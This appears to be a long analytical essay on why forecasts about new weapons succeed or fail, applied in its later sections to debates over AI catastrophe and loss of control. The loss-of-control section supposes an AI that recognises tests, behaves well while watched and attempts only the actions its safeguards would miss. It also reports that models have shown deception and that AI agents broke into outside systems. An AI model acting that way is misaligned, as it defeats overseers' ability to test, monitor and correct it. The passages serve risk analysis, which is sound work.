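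Forecasts that extrapolate from past data can be accurate. The average casualty rate for all the bombs dropped on Britain in the First World War would have predicted the rate in British cities in 1940 quite well. In *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, Mullins (2018) checked 435 predictions about subjects from population to spaceflight. Those that extended a measured trend succeeded 48% of the time, compared with 16% for those that relied on expert opinion, though nearly all the expert predictions came from one 1964 survey. Extending a trend requires a long run of data, which a new weapon does not have.

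Neglecting countermeasures can only make a forecast too high. This could explain the claims about large drones and Holtzendorff's belief that the British could not ration food. It does not explain the most famous case, the Air Staff's forecast, which allowed for British defences and was still far too high. Forecasters can also expect too much of countermeasures. Oppenheimer assumed that people in Hiroshima would be in shelters, but most were not.

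Interests can push a forecast either way. After 1918 the Royal Air Force exaggerated the results of its bombing when it needed to justify its existence, and the Air League, which opposed restrictions on flying, played down the danger of gas. But a strong interest doesn't always bias a forecast in its favor. General Groves, who ran the atomic bomb project, greatly underestimated the bomb's power. Holtzendorff badly wanted his submarine campaign, yet he forecast very accurately how much shipping it would sink. He was wrong about how soon Britain would give up, which nobody could measure in advance. An interest probably distorts a forecast most where it depends on something that can't be measured.

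When people mistake a planning figure for a best guess, their forecast is usually too high, because officials preparing for an attack plan for a bad one. Ministers made this mistake when they came to expect 600,000 deaths. That confusion does not excuse the rate of fifty casualties per ton, which the Air Staff presented as the record of actual raids. Caution can also lower an estimate, as it did when Fermi played down the chance of a chain reaction.

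Forecasters underestimated the submarine because they trusted the enemy to keep to the old rules, but that trust explains only this case. Other forecasts were wrong because they assumed too little restraint. Between the wars, most people expected armies to use gas because they had it, and in 1963 forecasters expected most countries that could build an atomic bomb to want one. Fisher did better by ignoring the enemy's character and asking what any submarine captain would have to do.

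Narrow evidence and interests thus explain both overestimates and underestimates, while the other three explanations, as usually stated, cover only one kind of error. The one-sided explanations can be more useful because they indicate which way to adjust a forecast. If officials chose a figure for planning, for example, their best guess was probably lower, but a reader who knows only that a forecaster had little evidence cannot tell whether to raise or lower the number.

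### American optimism about new weapons

In *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (2026), Herbert Lin, a Stanford researcher who works on technology and national security, asks why the American armed forces so often expect too much of new weapons in the short run. Interests are a large part of his explanation.

One of his examples is the rail gun, which fires projectiles with electricity and magnetic fields instead of explosives. Supporters promised a range of more than 200 nautical miles, and a navy research official called it a "revolutionary leap". In tests it fired projectiles at more than five times the speed of sound. But its barrels wore out quickly, its rate of fire was low, and ships could not supply enough power. The navy cancelled it in 2021 after spending about $500 million over fifteen years.

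Lasers attracted even grander claims. Sheila Widnall, a former air force secretary, said that a laser mounted in a Boeing 747 might rank with the atomic bomb and the microchip. The laser had to hit missiles just after launch, so the aircraft would have needed to circle slowly inside enemy airspace. Robert Gates, then defence secretary, thought this defied common sense, and the Pentagon put the aircraft into storage in 2011. Lin adds that no country has documented a laser destroying an enemy target in battle. That seems out of date, since Israel announced in May 2025 that its lasers had shot down enemy drones.

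Hypersonic missiles can manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound, and the manufacturer Lockheed Martin calls them a "game-changer". Russia has fired them at Ukraine, which shot down many of them. Lin reports that the rest did not do significantly more damage than ordinary ballistic missiles.

Lin thinks several influences combine to produce this optimism. People demand less evidence for good news than for bad, so an early success impresses them more than a later failure. The armed forces also teach their members never to accept defeat, which helps them more in battle than in judging a weapons programme. And a manager who is frank about a weapon's problems may lose its budget to a rival. Lin points out that outsiders can't tell whether a manager who sounds optimistic is sincere or only protecting the programme.

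In the 1980s, Caspar Weinberger, the US defence secretary, expected a missile shield to work because it was desirable. He called the goal of the programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative, "so eminently desirable that we can and will find solutions" to any problem. The programme spent tens of billions of dollars and deployed no weapons.

These examples are mostly disappointments, so we cannot tell from them how often promoters are wrong. Lin acknowledges that precision weapons and stealth aircraft, products of an earlier round of American investment, helped win the 1991 ground war against Iraq in 100 hours.

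Lin's account also fits the bombing forecasts only in part. Lin studies people who promise what their own side's weapons will do, while the British forecasts came largely from people preparing to be attacked. Both groups have reason to exaggerate, since a promoter gains when others believe in the weapon and an official in charge of hospitals gets blamed if there are too few beds. But they tend to exaggerate different parts of the forecast. Most of Lin's promoters were wrong about how well a weapon would work, whereas the bombers of 1937 worked and the planners were wrong about how much harm each ton of bombs would do.

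The remedies differ too. Lin recommends independent reviews and funding that grows only as a weapon passes its tests, which would have exposed the rail gun's problems sooner. These measures would have helped the Ministry of Health only if someone had tested what bombs do to houses and shelters, and the government was unwilling to pay for such tests before 1936. The Air Staff belongs partly in both groups, because it was estimating the threat from German bombers while asking for bombers of its own.

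### The fallacy of the last move

Lin also describes the fallacy of the last move, a term the physicist Herbert York introduced in 1969. It is the belief that a new weapon will bring a lasting and decisive advantage, as if the enemy would not respond.

Lin's main example is a missile that carries several warheads and can send each to a different target. The United States began deploying such missiles in the early 1970s, and many American officials assumed the Soviet Union would need a generation to match them. The Soviet Union soon built its own, and its missiles were larger, so each could carry more warheads.

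Both countries ended up less safe. Suppose each has 1,000 missiles in underground silos and needs two warheads to destroy one silo. With one warhead per missile, neither can destroy the other's whole force, because that would take 2,000 missiles. With ten warheads per missile, 200 missiles are enough. In a crisis, each side then has a reason to fire first, before it loses its own missiles.

A threatened country can make the same mistake about its defences and so underestimate the danger. In September 1944 senior British officers decided that the Allied advance had ended the rocket threat to London, two days before the first rocket landed there. Analysts who argued in 2022 that air defences could beat drones were right about large drones, but armies soon moved to drones too small and cheap for those defences.

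### Amara's law

According to the futurist Roy Amara's law, people overestimate a technology's effect in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Lin thinks this happens because early forecasts concentrate on a technology's direct uses, some of which fail, while its indirect uses take years to appear. Kathleen Hicks, a former deputy defence secretary, has pointed out that electricity's main military value came from powering radios, radar, satellites and much else, not from electrocuting enemy soldiers.

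Unplanned uses of a technology are hard to foresee. *Anticipating and Navigating Strategic Technological Surprise* (Langan Riekhof and Lin, 2026) suggests that governments may now be more likely to miss an unplanned use than the technology itself. For example, companies designed small quadcopter drones for hobbyists and aerial photography, and soldiers adapted them for scouting and bombing.

The weapons cases give the law mixed support. Bombing fits it, since planners overestimated the deaths per ton in 1937, but a raid on Tokyo in 1945 killed almost three times as many people per ton as they had assumed. Drones fit too, if the large ones of 2020 and the small ones of 2025 count as one technology. With nuclear weapons, the errors came in the opposite order. Most of the scientists who bet on the yield of the first test guessed too low, and American intelligence expected the first Soviet bomb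 at least five years later than it came, as Langan Riekhof and Lin note. Forecasters then overestimated how many countries would build one. Naval experts also underestimated the submarine before they overestimated it.

The law sets no length for the short run, so its defenders can usually find dates that fit. Lin illustrates the law with GPS. In 1977 government auditors criticised the project because the armed forces had not formally established that they needed it, and in the 1991 Gulf War a portable receiver still weighed eight kilograms. Today nearly every American military vehicle, ship and aircraft uses GPS. Its history is good evidence for the second half of the law but rather poor evidence for the first, because many people doubted GPS from the start.

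Success stories like GPS also make the second half look more reliable than it is. Lin remarks that people hear little about inventions that proved not worth the trouble, and experts can't have underestimated the long-run effect of a technology that never had one.

### How often technology forecasts come true

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, observes that people who think long-range forecasting works list predictions that look prescient, while those who doubt it list failures. Doubters often cite Vannevar Bush, who had led American science during the war and predicted in 1945 that intercontinental missiles would be impossible for many years. The Soviet Union tested one in 1957. Kott (2019), in *The Future of War Technology Whispers to Us From the Past*, contrasts such stories with studies in which 70% to 80% of predictions about military technology came true.

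Alexander Kott and Philip Perconti, the chief scientist and the director of the US Army Research Laboratory, ran one of those studies, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (2018). They took 81 predictions about 2020 from five works of the 1990s, including a war novel. Ten senior Army scientists scored each prediction from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true), and the average was 0.76. Predictions about information technology, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. The lowest-scoring category, at 0.50, was weapons fired at targets in plain view, which included lasers and electromagnetic guns.

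The scoring was generous in some ways. A prediction counted as true if any advanced country had built a system and proved it in tests, even if no army used it. The researchers dropped predictions that were too vague to judge, and they did not count new technologies that nobody had forecast. But they also removed the forecasters' caveats, which made the test harder. The judges all worked for the US Army, which uses such forecasts to decide what research to fund.

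The scores are also a poor measure of what a weapon does in war. One of the 81 predictions was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many ground targets. It could score as true in 2018 even if whoever made it did not foresee that cheap drones would cause most of the casualties in a major war.

Mullins was stricter about dates. A prediction succeeded only if the event came within 30% of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. A 1995 prediction for 2020, for example, had to come true between the middle of 2012 and the middle of 2027. Kott and Perconti would have marked that prediction right if the technology had arrived in 2008, but Mullins would not. By this stricter rule, 47 of 128 technology forecasts (37%) succeeded. Much of the gap between 37% and 76% probably comes from this difference in scoring.

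Other researchers have mostly found success rates below one half. In their 1967 book *The Year 2000*, Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed a hundred innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) judged that fewer than half had arrived in time, though about 80% of those in computing and communications had.

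For *An Assessment of the Science and Technology Predictions in the Army's STAR21* (2008), Lyons, Chait and Willcox asked senior Army scientists to grade forecasts from 1992 on 104 topics. The verdicts were split about evenly among "about right", "overestimated", "wrong" and "missed entirely", and the overall grade was about a C. The graders thought the forecasts had underestimated progress on very few topics. But leaving out a technology is also a way of underestimating it, and the worst omission was the World Wide Web.

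Fye et al. (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, found that events were as likely to come earlier than forecast as later, and Mullins found the same. These results may understate forecasters' optimism, because researchers can measure an error in timing only if the event happened. In Mullins's comparison, it had happened for 236 of the 423 forecasts. The rest included predictions of technologies that never arrived, which were often the most optimistic.

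Muehlhauser, who commissioned Mullins's study, thinks we can learn less from such studies than their accuracy percentages suggest. Few forecasters stated how confident they were, so a reader can't tell whether being right half the time was good or bad. A forecaster can also raise their score by predicting only easy things. And nobody asked ordinary educated people the same questions at the time, which would have shown how hard the questions were.

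### What fame does to a list of cases

Famous forecasts can give the wrong impression of whether experts usually overestimate or underestimate new weapons. Suppose experts make 150 bad forecasts, of which 100 are overestimates and 50 are underestimates. An unexpected disaster makes a better story than a predicted one that never happened, so suppose people remember 40% of the underestimates and only 5% of the overestimates. The famous cases will then be 20 underestimates and 5 overestimates. A reader who knows only those cases would conclude that experts underestimate new weapons four times as often as they overestimate them, even though overestimates were twice as common among the original 150.

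Choosing famous weapons also leaves out those that never worked. The rail gun was never used in war, so nobody could compare its predicted effects with real ones. Of the forecasts in the table that were mainly wrong about capability, three were too low and one was too high. Adding the rail gun, the airborne laser and the missile shield would raise the number that were too high to four. The impression that experts usually underestimate what a weapon can do may come largely from leaving out weapons that failed.

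To find out whether reasoning from a few attacks causes errors, a researcher would have to count its successes as well as its failures. In December 1944, British intelligence staff used data from a few months of rocket attacks to forecast the next ones, and they were off by less than a factor of two. Hardly anyone remembers that forecast, although it used much the same method as the famous failures.

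Single cases are useful for finding mistakes in reasoning, such as Halsbury's mistake about the dose of gas. But a forecaster cannot tell from a few famous cases whether the next estimate is likely to be too high or too low.

The scored studies avoid much of this selection, but they mostly measure whether a technology arrived. *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940* (Wise, 1976) also covers the effects of technology. It compares American predictions from those fifty years with what happened, and fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts did little better than non-experts.

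## Whether arguments about AI catastrophe repeat these errors

The most extreme effect forecasts about AI are that it could kill most people or permanently take control from humanity. Nobody can score these forecasts yet, but critics have compared them to the forecasts about bombing, as the historian Brett Holman did in a 2013 essay, *Douhet and the Singularity*. The Singularity is a predicted time when technology, especially AI, will change so fast that society and people become almost unrecognisable.

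Holman noticed that the air-power theorists thought the past was no guide to the next war, yet drew nearly all their evidence from the last one. In 1937, Frank Morison devoted three-quarters of a book to the raids on London and Paris twenty years earlier, and the rest to arguing that they gave only a hint of what was coming. Holman thought Ray Kurzweil, the best-known prophet of the Singularity, was doing the same when he extended trends in computer speed and human lifespan to predict immortality, and judged such forecasters "just as likely to be right" as the air-power theorists.

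Some people who warn about AI reason this way. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023) calls it shaky to argue from the past that AI will be safe, but it also describes AI's progress as exponential, which is itself a claim about the past.

Extrapolating to something new is not always a mistake, as Szilard showed when he imagined a chain reaction. It becomes one when the trend is in one thing and the conclusion is about another. Morison calculated that bombers flying at 250 miles an hour and sighted over Beachy Head, on the south coast, at 11 a.m. would reach central London at about 11.13. Within a couple of years Beachy Head had a radar station, which could detect bombers before they reached the coast. Morison's arithmetic was fine, but a bomber's speed does not determine how many people it kills or whether the survivors surrender.

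Holman's scepticism about what AI would be able to do now looks wrong. Kurzweil's 2005 book predicted human-level AI by 2029, and in September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. Holman's scepticism about AI's effects has been more accurate so far. Nobody has become immortal, and daily life would be quite recognisable to someone from 2013, although Kurzweil's date for the Singularity was 2045. Holman also relied on a single precedent. Atomic energy would have suggested the opposite conclusion, because Rutherford was sceptical about it and was wrong.

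### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a more detailed sceptical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to matter, since they count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, but they expect its effects to take decades. They also think people can stay in control of it by fairly ordinary means.

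New methods have to become useful products, and people then have to change how they work. American factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, because owners first had to redesign them. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous. One AI tool for detecting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it partly relied on doctors' own judgment.

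Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish how capable a system is from how much power it has. A highly capable system can do little without access to money, laboratories or weapons. They would therefore put less effort into giving AI good values and more into limiting its power, by monitoring it, fitting automatic cut-offs and giving each program only the access it needs.

They expect defences against misuse to adapt as well. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no way to detect whether the user is selling shoes or stealing passwords, so training it to refuse harmful requests will never work very well. Email filters and secure browsers can stop the fraud whether a person or an AI wrote the message, and AI can improve these defences.

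The argument from slow adoption is weakest for misuse, because criminals can try a new model without anyone's approval. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) and say the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more. Armies can also adopt technology quickly. Ukraine's drone production rose from thousands a year to millions a year within three years. The 2025 essay left out military AI, which limits its value as a guide to weapons.

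### The case that AI is abnormal

The AI Futures Project, which produced the *AI 2027* scenario, argued in its reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), that the boldest users will set the pace of adoption. While hospitals struggled with official tools, individual doctors began asking ChatGPT, and one study found that 76% had used it for clinical decisions. Another found that AI use among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year. These surveys count users, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor's figure measures hours, so the two sides can both be right. A doctor who checks one treatment plan a month with ChatGPT counts as a user but still does almost all of their work without it.

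The larger disagreement is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build even better ones. In 2025 the group expected this to begin within two to ten years and to produce systems far beyond human ability. AI companies would face few of the delays that hospitals face, because they can use a new model in their own research immediately.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that improvement would accelerate like this. *Summary*, an outline of his paper on the Singularity, explains his view that fifty years of rapidly improving hardware have brought diminishing returns in intelligence. If each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points to a chess program's rating, exponential growth in computing power produces only steady improvement. This is a good objection to assuming an intelligence explosion, but steady improvement still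 took chess programs far past the best human players.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat a danger that may not exist. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which a system does enormous harm by pursuing goals nobody intended, a "speculative" risk because research might show that its true probability is zero. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they object to basing decisions on estimates of that probability because they think there are no similar past events to count and no precise model to calculate from.

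The AI Futures Project replies that people should not treat an uncertain danger as if it were certainly absent. Its example is early March 2020, when some commentators doubted that covid-19 would become a disaster because the prediction relied on several unproven assumptions. The example favors the group's case, since the virus was already spreading fast, while nobody has yet seen an AI system take power from people. But the reply is correct, because ignorance justifies a wide range of estimates and gives no reason to choose the lowest.

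### Thorstad on inflated estimates

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 30 chance that engineered pandemics would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse, by 2100, and a 1 in 10,000 chance that natural ones would. *Exaggerating the risks* (Thorstad, 2023) examines the evidence Ord gave for these numbers.

Ord described leaks from laboratories, the spread of cheap biotechnology, and a Soviet weapons programme with 9,000 scientists. Thorstad agrees that these are dangerous but found no argument for how they would end civilisation. In a thousand-page report for the American government on risky virus research, the highest death toll considered was 80 million, about 1% of the world's population. One expert on the Soviet programme concluded that it had never produced a weapon that would change the outcome of a battle.

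Thorstad's complaint would also apply to the British figure of fifty casualties per ton, which officials kept using after they had forgotten where it came from. Ord's estimate of 1 in 30 is in one way harder to correct, because it is a personal judgement with no calculation to check, while anyone with the records could redo the Air Staff's calculation.

However, a poorly supported estimate is not necessarily too high. Thorstad argued that nobody would expect 10,000 repeats of covid-19 to cause even one existential catastrophe. In a comment on the post, Steven Byrnes pointed out that the right comparison is 10,000 natural pandemics of all kinds, some of which might be far deadlier than covid-19.

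Thorstad (2023) says in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that people also exaggerate the benefits of reducing these risks, and that one common mistake is to ignore other dangers. If humanity had a 10% chance of dying out each century from other causes, it would last about ten more centuries on average. Preventing an AI catastrophe would then save about ten centuries of human life, whereas some calculations assume millions.

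*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2025) rejects Thorstad's conclusion. Thorstad's low figure depends on the danger never falling. If there were even a 1% chance that people would soon make themselves safe for a million centuries, the average survival time would be about 10,000 centuries.

### The nuclear comparison

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that electricity is the wrong precedent for AI. It compares AI to nuclear, chemical and biological technologies, which have peaceful uses but can also kill enormous numbers of people, and it cites Rutherford's dismissal of atomic power. It also argues that governments can track advanced chips somewhat as they track uranium, and that rival countries will deter each other by threatening to sabotage any AI project that might give one of them lasting dominance.

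Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nuclear power is the right comparison for accidents with civilian AI. Countries raced to build bombs but not reactors, partly because a reactor accident mostly harms the country where it happens. In their 2026 essay, they also doubt that anything in AI is as hard to get around as the need for enriched uranium. The main techniques are widely known, and they estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones.

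Hatz argues that a comparison can be useful even where the two cases differ. After 1945 the United States proposed to put dangerous nuclear work under international control. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to preserve the American lead. A treaty that preserved one country's lead in AI would probably fail for the same reason.

The atomic bomb is good evidence that experts can be wrong about what is possible. It is weaker evidence about how much harm AI will do, because a working bomb needed only an aircraft to destroy a city, while AI usually needs more steps to cause a catastrophe. In *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, the former navy secretary Richard Danzig says that AI's military impact will depend mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

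### Misuse by people

Only some arguments about AI catastrophe involve a human attacker. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), an overview of bad outcomes, separates catastrophic misuse, such as a biological attack planned with AI, from loss of control, in which AI systems themselves disempower people or harm them on a large scale.

Arguments about AI misuse depend on the same four factors as a forecast of bombing, so forecasters can repeat most of the old mistakes. They can assume that a capable model makes the remaining steps easy, as many did before the laboratory trial with beginners. They can also underestimate the threat by expecting attackers to show restraint, as the Admiralty did with submarines, or by predicting too few attacks, as analysts did with small drones.

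The main error in the theory of the knock-out blow was the assumption that enough damage would force a surrender. A forecast of deaths from an engineered virus does not repeat this error, because it does not depend on anyone surrendering.

Correcting another old error can make forecasts of outbreaks worse. British planners treated Barcelona's worst raids as typical, and they would have done better to use the average for the whole war. But a virus can spread from person to person, so one outbreak can kill far more people than all the others together. Suppose that 99 outbreaks in a hundred kill ten people each and the other kills a million. The average is about 10,000 deaths per outbreak, and a forecaster who excluded the worst one as exceptional would predict only ten.

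### Loss of control

Loss-of-control arguments have no attacker to count, so they use a different chain. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith divided his into six steps and in 2021 gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier steps had happened:

| Step, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| People can build powerful AI systems that plan and act | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% |
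| Safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that look attractive | 40% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power over people, with serious results | 65% |
| They end up disempowering all of humanity | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |
| **All six** | **5%** |

Carlsmith later raised his total to over 10%. Modest changes are enough to do this, since raising each of his first five original estimates by a fifth gives 13%. If all six original estimates were instead one and a half times their correct values, the correct total would be under 0.5%.

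Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts the usual premise for the fourth step, that power helps with almost any goal, but argues that the step does not follow from it. Money would help with many of his own goals, but that doesn't mean he would rob a bank if he could get away with it, because he also cares about fairness and other people. Carlsmith's argument requires AI systems that want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would disempower everyone to get it.

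Much of the evidence for badly chosen goals comes from simple programs. One learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks language models understand people too well to make such mistakes on a catastrophic scale. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer sooner, and it refused. This is weak evidence, since a model can answer sensibly in conversation and still behave badly when it works alone. In 2026 AI agents broke into outside systems without any criminal directing them. Their good understanding of what people want did not prevent this, though the break-ins came nowhere near disempowering humanity.

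Loss-of-control arguments could repeat two of the historical errors. Predicting the end of human control because a program collects keys would be an extreme case of relying on narrow evidence. Assuming that great ability leads directly to total power would resemble Douhet's assumption that destroying cities would lead directly to surrender. These arguments could not repeat the Air Staff's mistake with casualties per ton, because nobody has a rate of harm from past takeovers to multiply.

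The history of weapons is a poor guide to countermeasures against AI systems that can adapt to them. German crews changed their tactics when British defences improved, but their bombs worked the same way whether or not anyone was testing them. A capable AI system might recognise a test, behave well until it was over, and then respond to the safeguards it met. Suppose three independent safeguards each catch 90% of harmful actions, so one harmful action in a thousand gets past all three. A system that could predict which actions they would miss could attempt only those.

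Narayanan and Kapoor accept that leading models have already shown some deception, but they consider it an engineering problem. Developers have advantages the British planners lacked, since they can examine a model's internal workings, run it thousands of times and retrain it. The AI Futures Project thinks such controls will help while AI is close to human ability but will fail against much more capable AI. It compares the problem to espionage, where computer security is not enough if an agency's own staff may be working for the enemy.

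Experts disagree about whether AI systems will behave like tools or like agents with their own aims. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in AI. Of these, 37% agreed that future systems would be tools without their own goals, while 51% expected advanced systems to develop drives for self-preservation and control. About 43% thought people generally overstated the catastrophic risks, yet 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them. Only a tenth of those invited replied, so these figures may not represent AI experts as a whole. The least worried respondents also knew the least about AI safety research, though this may be because worried people read more of it.

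### When a tenfold overestimate does harm

Governments have to choose precautions before anyone settles these arguments, so they need to know how much an error would cost. Suppose that a government sees a 5% chance that an AI-assisted attack will do $1 trillion of damage in the next ten years, when the true chance is 0.5%. It expects to lose $50 billion and should expect to lose $5 billion. With invented numbers, three possible precautions compare like this:

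| Precaution | Share of loss prevented | Cost | Net benefit on the estimate | True net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening orders for synthetic DNA | 40% | $0.5 billion | $19.5 billion | $1.5 billion |
| Banning the release of many useful models | 60% | $10 billion | $20 billion | −$7 billion |
| Sabotaging a rival country's AI project | 80% | $21 billion | $19 billion | −$17 billion |

The sabotage itself costs $1 billion. The other $20 billion is the expected cost of raising the chance of a $2 trillion war by one percentage point.

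Only the screening is worth its cost, although the three precautions look almost equally good on the government's estimate. After a tenfold overestimate, a precaution is still worth its cost only if its estimated benefit was more than ten times that cost. The estimated benefit was forty times the cost for screening, three times for the ban, and less than twice for sabotage.

In practice the government would not know which probability was right. If it thought 5% and 0.5% equally likely, it would expect to lose $27.5 billion. The ban would then be worthwhile, because it would prevent $16.5 billion of losses for $10 billion. It would not be worthwhile if the government gave the 5% figure less than about a 26% chance of being right. A doubtful forecast can therefore justify an expensive precaution, provided the doubt is not too strong. Narayanan and Kapoor would object that nobody has good grounds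 for assigning such chances. They prefer measures, such as screening, that help whichever side is right about AI.

Underestimates are expensive too. If the true chance were 5% and the government believed it was 0.5%, it would reject the ban and give up a net benefit of $20 billion.

Like the screening, Britain's gas masks were a sensible precaution even if gas was much less dangerous than Halsbury claimed. Sending patients home untreated to free hospital beds was more like the ban, because it harmed people immediately and so made sense only if the expected casualties arrived.

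### What an inflated threat can cost

Some of the greatest harm from an exaggerated threat comes from how governments treat each other. Fear of bombing was one of several reasons British ministers made concessions to Hitler in 1938. A government that overestimated a rival's AI might also make unnecessary concessions.

A country that fears a rival's AI might also attack. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the philosopher Bertrand Russell, normally a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and that the United States considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. They think some leaders who fear that a rival is about to gain a monopoly on power may consider attacking data centres. The threat of sabotage is supposed to prevent a dangerous race, but if those fears are exaggerated, two countries could go to war over a weapon that neither was close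 to having.

Exaggerating a threat can speed up an arms race even if nobody attacks. In the late 1950s many Americans believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By late 1961 American intelligence had found that the Soviets had very few, but the United States went on to deploy about a thousand of its own.

Restrictions at home can do harm too. Narayanan and Kapoor's 2026 essay describes how the American government once restricted exports of encryption software because it feared that criminals would use it, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. Narayanan and Kapoor fear that controls on AI would have to keep getting stricter as powerful models became cheaper to build, and would leave the technology in the hands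 of a few companies.

False alarms also make later warnings harder to believe. *Critical Review of The Precipice* makes this point against high estimates of existential risk, and quotes Ord's own advice to readers not to exaggerate, because people already tend to dismiss such claims as hyperbole.
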